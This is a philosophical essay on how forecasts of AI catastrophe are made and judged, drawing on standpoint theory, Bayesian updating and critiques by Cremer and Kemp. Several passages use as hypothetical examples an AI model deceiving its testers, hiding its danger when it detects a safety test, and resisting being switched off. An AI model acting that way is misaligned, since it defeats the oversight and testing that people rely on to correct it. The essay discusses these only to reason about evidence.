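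Crary's argument applies to probabilities only with the further premise that judging how likely an AI catastrophe is requires the same sensitivity as judging what is good, and that forecasters suppress this sensitivity when they produce a detached number. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* offers some support for the first half of this premise. Crary holds that people can't understand social life at all from a neutral position, because actions and institutions make sense only to someone who grasps the values involved. Suppose the managers of a warehouse want to know whether there will be a strike. An accountant who compares wages with those of other firms may see no reason for one. A union organizer may see that a strike is close because her moral sensitivity helps her understand that the workers feel humiliated by the way supervisors time their toilet breaks.

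Estimates of AI catastrophe contain social predictions of this sort. A simple estimate might multiply the chance that companies build a superintelligence (say 80%) by the chance that it turns out misaligned (30%) and the chance that people then fail to stop it (40%), which gives 9.6%. If someone with a better sense of how governments and workers will respond lowered the first figure to 40%, the result would fall to 4.8%. But it is hard to see how that understanding would help much with the second figure, which depends largely on how training shapes a machine's goals. The first half of the premise is therefore plausible for some parts of an estimate and weak for others.

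The second half is harder to defend. Crary says the effects of efforts to change society belong to "the unpredictable realm of politics". But politics is at least partly predictable, since superforecasters have done measurably well on short-range political questions. If it were wholly unpredictable, nobody could give a useful probability for anything involving it, which would undermine those who dismiss the danger from AI as much as those who warn of it. The union organizer can also put the chance of a strike at 70%. She may find the number a crude summary of what she knows, but the managers would still do better to use her estimate than the accountant's.

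## The case for keeping the numbers and widening who makes them

The managers of that warehouse would do even better to ask both the accountant and the organizer, and perhaps a driver who would have to cross the picket line. Each can see part of what determines whether there will be a strike. Reformers of catastrophe forecasting give much the same advice. They accept that every estimate reflects the position of whoever makes it, but they want to keep estimating and use other partial views to correct each one.

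The fullest case for reform came from two researchers inside the field, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they asked how scholars could study human extinction without building their own values into the results. They argue mainly from democratic theory and research on disasters, and don't invoke Haraway or standpoint theory. In Harding's classification they would come closest to the feminist empiricists, because they want people with different biases to catch one another's mistakes.

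### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp think the field was founded on a cluster of ideas that still dominates it, which they call the techno-utopian approach. Its followers tend to be transhumanists, who see great value in moving beyond the present human form, for example through vastly longer lives or minds that run on computers. They also tend to be total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and so count the creation of a happy person as a gain. Combined with a strong version of longtermism, these views imply that the worst thing that could happen is the loss of a future containing trillions of happy posthumans. Few writers hold every part of this approach, and Cremer and Kemp present it as an ideal type.

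The philosopher Nick Bostrom built these values into the definition of existential risk. In a 2013 paper he described "technological maturity" as the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, and counted any permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe. Under this definition, if humanity lived peacefully and fairly for a billion years with roughly the technology it has now, that would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone next year.

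Most people would probably find it odd to put those two futures in one category. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unusual view may still be correct, but they think it's risky for a whole field to rely on one. Their evidence that the view is unusual is fairly weak. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians, and 90% of the 760 people who answered a transhumanist association's survey in 2007 were male. Philosophers don't represent people in general, and a survey of transhumanists doesn't measure how many other people would agree with them.

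Toby Ord's definition is less specific. He calls an existential catastrophe the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he would leave deciding what that potential is to a "Long Reflection" once humanity is safe. Cremer and Kemp answer that you can't identify threats to something before you know what it is. They also see an advantage in Bostrom's bluntness, since readers can argue with values stated openly, while a vague definition may contain the same values unnoticed. Haraway made a very similar argument for stating one's position.

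This criticism affects some forecasts much more than others. Ord's figures of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 6 for all causes together are both probabilities of his broad event, though journalists have repeatedly reported the second as a chance of extinction. But Hubinger was talking about the death of every human, and the Forecasting Research Institute about the death of a tenth of humanity, and people can understand both without a theory of the good future.

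### Ranking the dangers

Cremer and Kemp argue that even with a plain definition, the field's habits affect which dangers rank highest. Researchers tend to ask of each hazard separately whether it could kill everyone. Climate scientists have a great deal of data, which makes it hard to tell a story in which warming directly kills everyone. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can yet rule out the stories about it. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field that works like this "will end up writing science fiction", since a danger can rank higher because people know less about it.

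They are right about the bias, but it doesn't show that AI is the smaller danger. An engineer who has inspected only one of two bridges has good reason to worry more about the other.

Cremer and Kemp would replace the search for a single lethal hazard with methods from disaster research, in which risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how people respond. Two earthquakes in 2010 show why the hazard alone is a poor predictor of deaths. Chile's earthquake released about 500 times as much energy as Haiti's but killed some 500 people, while Haiti's killed more than 100,000. Chile had strict building codes, and the Haitian earthquake struck near a crowded capital. For AI, the hazard might be a system that can shut down a power grid. The number of deaths would also depend on how many hospitals use that grid, whether their generators work, and what the government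 does next.

The response to a predicted catastrophe can itself be dangerous. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them, and the threat of extinction would be the largest emergency anyone could invoke. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's discussion of a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones so that officials can stop a catastrophic invention in time. A forecaster who counts only the hazard will miss any harm these measures would do.

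Cremer and Kemp also criticize technological determinism, the assumption that people will develop any powerful technology sooner or later, whatever anyone decides. This assumption can directly affect a p(doom), because a forecaster who holds it sets the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence close to 100%, while a political scientist who has studied arms treaties might not. Cremer and Kemp give the example of weather warfare. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a convention banned such methods in 1976, and research seems to have dwindled. However, weather modification had made nobody rich, so governments gave up much less than they would by stopping AI.

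### What they would change

Cremer and Kemp want to divide the subject into separate inquiries. What they call extinction ethics would cover how bad extinction would be, and existential ethics would cover which kinds of society are worth having. Other researchers would study what causes global catastrophes and what could turn one into extinction. Two people can then agree that the probability of extinction is 2%, even if one dreads it because eight billion people would die and the other because trillions would never be born. Cremer and Kemp expect the separation to be imperfect. They think risk analysis will always be partly subjective, but that precise definitions and stated assumptions can make it less so.

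They also want a wider range of people in the field and assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on its policy advice before governments act on it. Their best argument for this is that the people who would bear a risk should have a say in accepting it, which would be a good reason even if citizens were bad at forecasting.

Cremer and Kemp go further and expect varied groups to be more accurate. They rely on a theorem and simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a varied group of problem solvers can beat a group of individually better ones. Each solver in the model searches in its own way and gets stuck in a different place, so another can carry on from there. But every solver can also recognize a better solution as soon as one of them finds it. Members of a forecasting panel can't do this, because nobody can check whether a newcomer's estimate of 3% is an improvement on 20%.

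Cremer and Kemp also argue that democracies limit harm. They mention that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments, so much so that some experts complain about public fear of nuclear power. The nuclear example partly counts against them. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so voters who close reactors and burn coal instead are cautious about the wrong thing.

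### Two objections

Cremer (2021) announced the paper in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Cremer reported that the published text was version 28, that more than twenty people had reviewed it, and that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication for fear of offending funders. People from two of those funders, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, replied that they welcomed such work. The fear could still have distorted the field's forecasts. If researchers who think their colleagues have misjudged the risk keep quiet, the published estimates will show more agreement than there is among researchers. Cremer proposed more varied sources of funding, protection for whistle-blowers and more bottom-up control over grants.

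One reader on the Forum asked whether the paper's complaint also applies to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. IPCC authors are disproportionately highly educated white men from Western countries, they care more about the environment than the average voter, and governments listen to them. Yet hardly anyone would want a random sample of the public to do their work instead.

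Cremer and Kemp did not propose that citizens replace experts. A citizens' assembly on climate change hears from climate scientists and then considers what to do, which scientists have no special authority to decide. The IPCC also has safeguards that AI forecasters lack when they estimate p(doom). Governments nominate authors from all over the world, outside experts review the drafts, and delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, posted on the Forum, proposes a similar body that would report where experts from around the world agree, where they disagree and what remains uncertain.

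The reader was right that the complaint also applies to the IPCC. In *Adverse Climate*, IPCC authors from the most recent full assessment describe barriers that limited participation by women, people of colour, scientists from the Global South and non-native English speakers. They add that diversity statistics don't capture the problem, because some contributors were present but marginalized. They want to reform the panel, not discard its findings. The composition of a forecasting panel arguably matters more for AI, because temperature records would eventually expose a bad climate model whoever built it, and AI forecasters have no such records.

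Another objection starts from moral uncertainty. If nobody knows which moral theory is right, it may be fair to give each group extra influence over the things it cares about most. A town might have one committee for its library and another for its football ground. If both committees mirror the whole town, the few people who love the library may lose every vote about it. Both groups get more of what they want if keen readers run the library and football fans run the ground. Longtermists could likewise claim a large share of the research on extinction, on the grounds that people with other values run almost everything else.

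This bargain works as long as the library's decisions affect only the library. But measures against extinction might include worldwide surveillance or a halt to AI, which would affect everybody. The objector can reply that modern democracies consult many other people before adopting such measures, so a group that dominates a small research field won't dominate policy as a result. The bargain also assumes that few others care about the subject, which was easier to believe in 2021 than in 2026, when dozens of journalists were asking Véliz to comment on it.

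A better reply is that the bargain concerns whose goals a field should serve, whereas a p(doom) is a prediction. Keen readers may deserve more say over what the library buys, but that doesn't make them better at predicting whether its roof will collapse.

### A prior as a view from somewhere

Cremer and Kemp explain why more people should take part, but not how their knowledge could enter a calculation. In *Situated Bayes*, Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller (2025) suggest that it could enter through the prior. They are a mathematician, a participatory design researcher and a media scholar, and they draw on both Haraway and Harding. They start from subjective Bayesianism, which treats probabilities as credences. Some scientists distrust it because its calculations start from somebody's opinion. Schindler and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because a person's prior can partly represent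 their standpoint.

Schindler and colleagues illustrate the appeal of Bayesian methods with the ten most common words in a special issue of their journal. They examine how the number of times a word occurs relates to the number of articles it occurs in. Ordinary regression produces the one straight line that best fits the ten points. On a graph that line looks like a law, although the contributors followed no law in choosing their words. The Bayesian version starts with a prior over many possible lines and updates it on the ten points, which leaves many plausible lines, of which they plot 500. Most slope upwards, but they spread out enough that no single line looks authoritative.

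Statisticians also use techniques called elicitation to turn an expert's knowledge into a prior. An interviewer might ask a flood engineer what level a river has an even chance of exceeding next winter, then what level it has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding, and fit a curve to the answers. Schindler and colleagues propose that the "expert" could be the person with "epistemic privilege", standpoint theory's term for being better placed to know something.

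Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests how a wider group of people might contribute to AI forecasts. From 2016 the government sent welfare recipients debt notices that an automated system had calculated by an unlawful method, and it continued for more than three years despite their complaints. Some estimates of p(doom) include the chance that an institution will switch off a harmful system in time. People who received the notices know something about that, and an interviewer could ask them how long such institutions usually take to respond to complaints. Their experience comes from one department and a system that could not resist being switched off, so it would inform only part of an estimate.

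Schindler and colleagues worry that the numbers in their own proposal leave out too much of what they represent. Somebody who spent two years disputing a false debt knows which office ignored her and what excuse it gave, and "30%" preserves none of this. They also wonder whether people can describe their own position well enough to turn it into a prior. A researcher who just enters an identity, such as "Kenyan" or "engineer", still faces the hard question of how it affects her beliefs.

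Schindler and colleagues' most interesting doubt is that all five hundred lines on the graph share a pair of axes, so whoever chose the axes decided what the lines could be about. This limits how much more open-minded five hundred lines are than one. A survey that collected a p(doom) from people in every country would have the same limitation, because everyone would be answering a question that somebody else had chosen. They also note that the mathematician Émile Borel proposed measuring beliefs by the bets people would accept, and that surveillance businesses now make good use of Bayesian statistics. They admit that these connections are "good grounds for being suspicious of the argument we are trying to make".

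### When shared evidence fails to settle it

The choice of prior matters less if plenty of evidence follows, but early evidence can widen a disagreement. Suppose two people agree that a finding is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The finding moves one person from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to about 2.9% (3 to 99), and the other from 20% (1 to 4) to about 43% (3 to 4). The gap grows from 19 percentage points to 40, just as it grew at first for the earlier pair who started at 1% and 30%. More findings of the same strength would widen it further before closing it.

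| Findings so far | Person starting at 1% | Person starting at 20% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 43% | 40 |
| 3 | 21% | 87% | 66 |
| 5 | 71% | 98% | 27 |
| 8 | 98.5% | 99.9% | 1.4 |

The second person's odds remain about 25 times the first person's throughout, but once both think catastrophe almost certain, their percentages are nearly the same. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved more generally in 1962 that two people's forecasts will almost surely converge as shared evidence accumulates, provided that neither rules out anything the other considers possible. A Bayesian can therefore accept that everyone starts from a particular position and still expect their forecasts to agree eventually.

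But the table holds only if each finding adds something new. Suppose a laboratory catches a model deceiving its testers, and then seven closely related models doing the same. Anyone who knew about the first would have half expected the others, so the eight reports might count as only two independent findings. After two findings, our pair would be at 8% and 69%.

They might also disagree about what a finding means. The person who started at 20% may consider deception three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe. The other may think that catching it shows the safeguards are working, and that such catches are twice as likely in a world that will be fine. The same report then raises the first person's estimate to 43% and lowers the other's to 0.5%, and each further report of this kind widens the gap. Anyone who accepts the thesis of situated knowledge would expect such disagreements.

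Adding more people to a forecasting panel doesn't solve this problem. It widens the range of priors, which shows more accurately how little anyone knows, but a government would still have to decide what to do with estimates of 3% and 43%. Any rule for combining them would favour some priors over others.

### Asking why people disagree

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, would want to hear the two people's reasons before anyone combined their answers. Their paper is about the people who label data for AI systems, test them for dangerous behaviour and draw up rules for them, and it doesn't discuss forecasts of catastrophe. Fazelpour and Fleisher explicitly endorse standpoint theory, in the form of the three theses about situated knowledge, achievement and epistemic advantage.

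Fazelpour and Fleisher worry mainly that AI developers discard disagreement they could have learned from. Suppose ten people label an online post containing a coded insult that only two of them recognize. A majority vote records the post as harmless, and the finished dataset may not show that anyone disagreed, although the two were right. Adding more people from the insulted group might not fix this. According to the achievement thesis, the ability to recognize the insult may come from having discussed and resisted such abuse with others, which not every member of the group has done. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore advise developers to work with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups.

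A forecasting panel that followed this advice would, for example, look for people who had organized against the Robodebt scheme rather than fill a quota of Australians. But campaigners have usually reached firm conclusions about the institutions they oppose, so selecting them may predetermine the panel's forecasts.

Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that disagreement matters on factual questions, where it is commonly dismissed as noise, and not only on subjective ones, such as whether a joke is offensive. In one of their examples, a tester knows of other datasets that someone could combine with an AI system's output, so she sees that the output threatens people's privacy. Her colleagues miss this, and averaging their scores would make her look eccentric. The same point applies to p(doom), since whether AI will kill everyone is a factual question. One person on a panel might know something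 decisive about power grids that would be lost in the median.

She could pass it on only if the others heard her reasons. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite evidence that groups whose members disagree do better on logical puzzles, because each side looks for support for its own view and for flaws in the other's. Forecasters do have a reason to keep people apart, since a confident or senior member can sway the others. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a sensible compromise. Participants answer alone, read one another's reasons without names attached, and then answer again.

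Disagreement can also be evidence about how far to trust one's own reasoning, which Fazelpour and Fleisher call higher-order evidence. If the person at 43% learns that an equally well-informed colleague is at 2.9%, both have some reason to be less confident. Agreement counts for more when people have reached it by different routes. If ten alignment researchers who read the same essays all say 20%, their agreement is little better evidence than one researcher's estimate. It becomes considerably stronger evidence if a virologist and a union organizer also arrive at 20%, each for their own reasons. This may be the best argument for widening a forecasting panel, because it would hold even if the newcomers were no more accurate than the existing members.

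A published median hides all of this. In a panel of nine, the median is 1% whether everyone says 1% or five people say 1% and four say 30%. A panel could easily publish the individual answers with a paragraph of reasons for each. That might ease Crary's doubts about inclusion a little, because the panel would take newcomers' reasons as seriously as their percentages, though it would still ask them for a percentage.

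## The case that an estimate should be judged apart from its author

Once a panel has published its members' reasons, a reader may be able to judge those reasons without knowing who gave them. Defenders of catastrophe forecasting can therefore argue that how well the evidence supports a p(doom) doesn't depend on who states it, and that the forecaster's salary, sex or friends are irrelevant.

People who argue that an estimate should be judged apart from its author want to avoid what logicians call the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating an account of where a belief came from as proof that it is false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while dozing by a fire, when he dreamt of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a very unreliable source of chemistry, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves, for example why swapping any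 one of its six hydrogen atoms for chlorine gives the same substance. That evidence would have justified accepting the ring even if Kekulé had made up the dream.

The charge of genetic fallacy works much better as a defence of the arguments behind a p(doom) than of the bare number. Suppose a programmer argues that a capable machine will resist being switched off because it can't finish any task once it is off. A listener can look for a flaw in that argument without knowing anything about the programmer. But "10% by 2036" on its own contains no reasoning to inspect, so she can only decide how far to trust the person who said it. She may then fairly ask about that person's standpoint, as a court may ask where a witness was standing.

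### When the source of a belief counts against it

Philosophers have a more careful way to use a belief's origin against it, called a debunking argument. The source lowers confidence in the belief only if it would have produced the same belief whether or not the belief was true. If a smoke alarm sounds all day whether or not there is a fire, you learn nothing about fire from hearing it. When you discover that the alarm is broken, you should go back to whatever you thought before it went off, rather than conclude that the house is safe.

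A listener can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a researcher's bias should weaken his warning. Say she gives catastrophe a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, before she hears it. If he had a 90% chance of issuing the warning in a dangerous world and a 30% chance in a safe one, it triples her odds and raises her estimate to about 14%. Suppose instead that pressure from his friends raised his chance of warning in a safe world to 60%. The warning then multiplies her odds by only 1.5, and her estimate rises to about 7%. The warning would leave her estimate unchanged only if he was equally likely to issue it in both worlds, and even then she would stay at 5% rather than fall to zero.

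A critic has to show more than a link between forecasters' social position and their worry about AI. Cave's suggestion that clever people expect the cleverest to rule may explain why programmers fear superintelligence. To debunk the fear, the critic would also have to show that programmers would be just as afraid if the evidence pointed the other way.

It is hard to show that a forecaster's social position explains an estimate when people in similar positions disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both men in the same field who received the same award and worked in the same laboratory for a time in the late 1980s. They have reached opposite conclusions about the danger of AI, and nothing they have in common can explain the difference. A philosopher interviewed in 3:16 AM's *A Mind With a View* uses the same reasoning against the claim that Western theories of knowledge have a masculine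 bias. Men have dominated philosophy almost everywhere and have produced dualism, monism and much else, so their being men can't explain why one tradition took the form it did. A shared background might still explain what everyone in a group overlooks. For example, Hinton and LeCun could both know little about how a welfare office handles complaints.

A critic could make a stronger argument by examining how a forecaster responds to evidence. A forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and give a model a 50% chance of failing an upcoming safety test. If a failure would raise her estimate to 30%, a pass must lower it to 10%, because the average of her possible later estimates has to equal her present one. Some people say that a failed test shows AI is dangerous and a passed test shows it has learned to hide the danger. If both results raise their estimate, they have broken this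 rule, and they would be just as alarmed if AI were safe. A critic who showed that forecasters do this would have a real debunking argument.

Distrusting a passed safety test does not prove that a forecaster is reasoning badly. If models can often tell when someone is testing them, a pass is weak evidence of safety, and a forecaster might reasonably lower an estimate of catastrophe only from 20% to 19%. That is coherent if the forecaster expected a pass with 95% probability and would have raised the estimate to 39% after a failure.

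A reader can also learn from a forecaster's change of mind while ignoring his starting estimate. Suppose a lifelong pessimist reads about a new alignment technique and lowers his probability of catastrophe from 96% to 80%. His odds have fallen from 24:1 to 4:1, a factor of six. A reader who attributes his starting estimate to temperament can still divide her own odds by six, which lowers her probability from 10% to about 2%. A headline reporting only his 80% would leave out the size of his update. She does have to trust his judgment of the technique, which may also depend on his position.

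### Motives and distraction

Most public objections to warnings of AI catastrophe concern the motives and priorities of the people issuing the warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects such objections from the press and restates them as arguments with explicit premises. One of its sources is the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. The paper doesn't discuss standpoint theory or attribute the finished arguments to any particular critic.

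Swoboda and colleagues examine what they call the Distraction Argument. According to this argument, talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, the researchers ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

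Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument "lacks empirical support", though they allow that some distraction may occur. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry about catastrophe. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks, roughly the reverse of what the argument predicts.

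Their evidence is fairly thin. It consists of a few laws, some company statements and a blog post that used measures such as Google searches, so it does not refute the charge, which remains unproven. They also reply too quickly to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominates the discussion. They answer that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk. But a professor, a senator and a philanthropist may have much the same social position, and a standpoint theorist would ask whether people from other positions were included.

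In any case, like Crawford's complaint about hand-wringing, none of the four effects has any bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. A reader might reasonably check the paper's examples with extra care because of that affiliation. Rejecting them because of it would be the genetic fallacy, since the governor vetoed the bill regardless of who reports it.

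### Turning the argument on low estimates and critics

If an author's interests and social position count against a high estimate of AI risk, they count against a low one too. Swoboda and colleagues note that the tobacco and energy industries typically played down the dangers of their products, and an AI executive who calls extinction far-fetched fits that pattern. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice such a thing happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he had left the company and was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because malicious people might use it. A critic who believes executives exaggerate the danger to advertise their products has to explain why Schmidt grew more worried after he left.

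Academic critics also have social positions that can influence their judgment. A professor who studies discrimination in hiring software has grants, students and a reputation that depend on people caring about present harms, and her colleagues may find talk of superintelligence embarrassing. None of this makes her wrong, but when she dismisses a forecaster's alarm because of his position, he could dismiss her scepticism just as easily for the same reason.

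One side may be more biased than the other, but anyone who wants to discount one side's estimates more heavily has to show that they respond less to evidence. Discounting everybody doesn't avoid the problem of bias, because the listener is then left with her own prior, which her own background also shaped.

In 2018 Peter Boghossian, James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose tried to debunk the academic critics' own journals, in effect by testing whether reviewers would accept a feminist paper even if it made no sense. For *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, they posed as a scholar called Stephanie Moore. By their own summary, the paper argued that AI is dangerous because its makers program it with masculine and imperialist ideas of reason, and that straight white men know this and fear that machines will subordinate them as they have subordinated others. Its proposed remedy was to give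 AI "plural and irrationalist knowledges" and put it in charge of humanity.

They sent it to the journal *Feminist Theory*. In July 2018 the journal told "Dr. Moore" that two experts thought it was a strong piece, and it invited minor revisions. The only comment that Boghossian and colleagues print is a request to shorten the text and follow the journal's style. The paper was still under review when they published their account, and the journal never accepted it.

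The letter embarrasses the journal, but it is a weak debunking argument. It reports one unfinished decision, described by people who set out to produce it, with no comparison to how reviewers in other fields treat bad papers. Even if the journal's approval is worthless, a reader who learns this should return to her earlier view of feminist critiques. She has no new reason to reject Haraway or Harding, who didn't write the hoax and whose arguments it doesn't answer.

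The hoax also illustrates why a claim's origin can't settle whether it is true. The hoaxers didn't believe their thesis, but they cited a real 2017 study in *Science* showing that software can learn human stereotypes from ordinary text, and that finding is no less true because they cited it. The paper's idea that men fear machines will do to them what they have done to others is close to what Crawford had sincerely suggested two years earlier. It should be judged on the evidence for it, and the hoaxers' insincerity isn't evidence either way.

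### The bias paradox

Feminist philosophers had already met the symmetry problem in their own work. Louise Antony recalls in *The Importance of Being Partial* (2022) that scholars in the 1980s showed in one field after another that men's dominance had distorted the results. Many of them also attacked the ideal of impartiality, arguing that everyone sees from some particular position. Antony noticed that this attack seemed to undermine their criticism of men's bias, because if impartiality is an illusion, it is unclear what is wrong with men's partiality. She called this the bias paradox.

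In *The bias paradox*, Heikes (2004) argues that the paradox threatens anyone who gives up on pure impartiality, feminist or not. That includes most forecasters. A Bayesian who grants that every credence starts from a personal prior has no obvious grounds for calling a critic's prior biased.

Antony herself answers that a bias is just a leaning, and that we couldn't learn anything without some, because any set of observations fits endless hypotheses. She argues that children can master a language by age four because they are born ready to consider only certain kinds of grammar. But a leaning that helps in one setting can mislead in another. It is usually prudent to generalize quickly about danger, as people do when they agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although very few ticks do. The same habit led many Americans to fear Muslims after September 2001. Antony concludes that you can't sort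 good biases from bad ones by where they come from, because whether a bias is good depends on the environment in which people use it.

Antony makes an exception for wanting a particular answer. Habits of thought are worth keeping when they lead to successful predictions, but experience doesn't correct a desire, which is why tobacco companies shouldn't pay for research on smoking. She therefore wants a field to include people with different interests, whereas the philosopher Helen Longino wants people with different beliefs. By Antony's standard, Véliz's question about conflicts of interest is more damaging to a p(doom) estimate than Crawford's remarks about affluent white men.

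Antony's defence of ordinary biases doesn't extend to forecasts of extinction. A bias that helps someone predict elections can prove useful within a few years, but nobody can test a bias about extinction in the same way.

Haraway can answer the paradox by denying that partiality is a fault. She calls "partiality and not universality" the condition of being heard to make rational claims. The fault lies in hiding one's position, since that prevents other people from questioning it. But some bad forecasters hide nothing. A man may announce that he is a well-paid programmer who reads only other programmers, and his estimate may still be badly wrong.

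Harding needs a stronger answer, because she claims that some starting points lead to less distorted knowledge than others. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she also takes as her motto Haraway's line that feminist objectivity "means quite simply situated knowledges", and critics say she can't hold both views. Engqvist sets out their objection in steps in *The Bias Paradox* (2020).

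1. All knowledge depends on social position.
2. Some standpoints are less partial and less distorted than others.
3. If some are less distorted, then not all knowledge depends on social position.
4. So all knowledge depends on social position, and not all of it does.

The third step looks plausible because ranking the standpoints seems to require a measure that belongs to none of them. Engqvist avoids it by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits what the person already believes, and objectively justified if that fit tends to lead to the truth. In his example, loosely based on a real case, two scientists want to know why rhesus monkeys mate more when the females are ovulating. Karl assumes that males take the initiative and spends months trying to find out how they can tell. Josephine, tired of seeing females left out of such research, guesses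 correctly that the females start it. Both scientists reason from assumptions that their own lives have made natural, but only Josephine's assumptions lead to the truth.

Harding therefore doesn't contradict herself. But people learned who was right by observation, as they did with the baboons, so a critic of p(doom) can't use the distinction to tell which forecasters resemble Josephine.

The philosopher Kristina Rolin's solution, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, may be more useful here. People are entitled to certain assumptions by default. Which assumptions these are depends on the context, so the standard of impartiality is situated too. In one natural reading, a forecaster may assume that companies will go on building more capable systems until somebody gives a specific reason for doubt, such as a past case in which a ban on a profitable technology held. The forecaster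 then has to defend the assumption or drop it. Saying that he believes it because he is a programmer doesn't oblige him to do either, since it gives no specific reason to doubt the assumption.

Elizabeth Anderson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, argues that values may guide an inquiry provided they don't rule out in advance the discovery that they are mistaken. For example, women who investigate whether women can do mathematics have to presuppose their own competence, but this is harmless as long as they publish their calculations, because anyone can then find the errors. By the same test, a forecaster should be able to name results that would lower her estimate, and a critic should be able to name results that would convince him the danger is real.

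### What a signed number adds

Haraway's answer makes accountability central, and defenders of numerical forecasts can claim accountability as their strength. Hickman (2024), who doesn't mention Haraway, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that everyone makes claims about the future and that probabilities make those claims easier to compare and criticize. Hickman worked at Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent learned in 1951 that asking for odds can reveal hidden disagreement. His office had agreed on a report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", but when he asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

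Numbers also let readers see when forecasters change their minds. On 15 December 2021 Metaculus users gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by 28 January, when President Biden was speaking of a "distinct possibility", and to 70% by 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Biden's phrase can't be scored because it doesn't give a probability, but anyone can now work out that the December forecast has a Brier score of 0.44 and the February one 0.09.

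Another of Hickman's examples contains an error that helps illustrate the point. One person puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Both then imagine that AI helps someone shut down the American power grid for a day, an event the first had given a 1% chance and the second 80%. Hickman has the first person raise their estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The second person's new estimate is consistent with their earlier ones, but the first person's is not. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, gives a risk of one in 100,000 from that route alone, ten times the first person's original estimate of the total risk. Their estimate after the attack could be at most one in ten thousand. Nobody could have found this mistake if the first person had only called the risk remote and then worrying.

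Haraway wants science to be a model of what is "contestable and contested", and a signed, dated number is easier to contest than an official's warning of "serious risk". The number is only partly "locatable" in her broad sense, though, because a name and a date show who made the estimate and when, but little about the standpoint behind it. Two people can both sign "10% by 2036", one because she fears engineered viruses and the other because he fears a machine that seeks power. A critic would learn far more about where either of them stands from a signed page of reasons, even one without a number.

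People also drop the definition of an estimate as they repeat it, as happened with Amodei's 25%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, complain that "pseudo-quantification" gives speculation unearned credibility. Attaching the author's name does little to prevent this when people repeat the figure without its definition.

Hickman suggests holding forecasters accountable through their record on near-term questions about AI. Someone who has been surprised by AI progress every year for a decade has probably misunderstood something, and that should count against their long-term forecasts. But a good record on how fast AI improves is only indirect evidence about whether it will kill anybody, and the people who keep these records are mostly other forecasters. A nurse whose hospital might close in a blackout can look up Hubinger's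 10%, with his name and the date attached, but Hubinger has no obligation to answer if she asks what he knows about hospitals.

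## Whether a probability can be free of its author's values and position

A forecaster who did answer the nurse might say that his values have nothing to do with his 10%. The number is his judgement of how likely extinction is, and she and everyone else can decide what to do about it. Many scientists would describe their own work similarly. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s over whether anyone can divide the work so neatly. Much of the recent argument concerns climate science, where people also publish probabilities of events with no close precedent.

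### The cost of a mistake

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make moral judgements as part of their work. *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* (Parker, 2014) explains Rudner's reasoning. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a medical procedure is safe for children than that a batch of shampoo bottles meets its specifications. Philosophers call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk.

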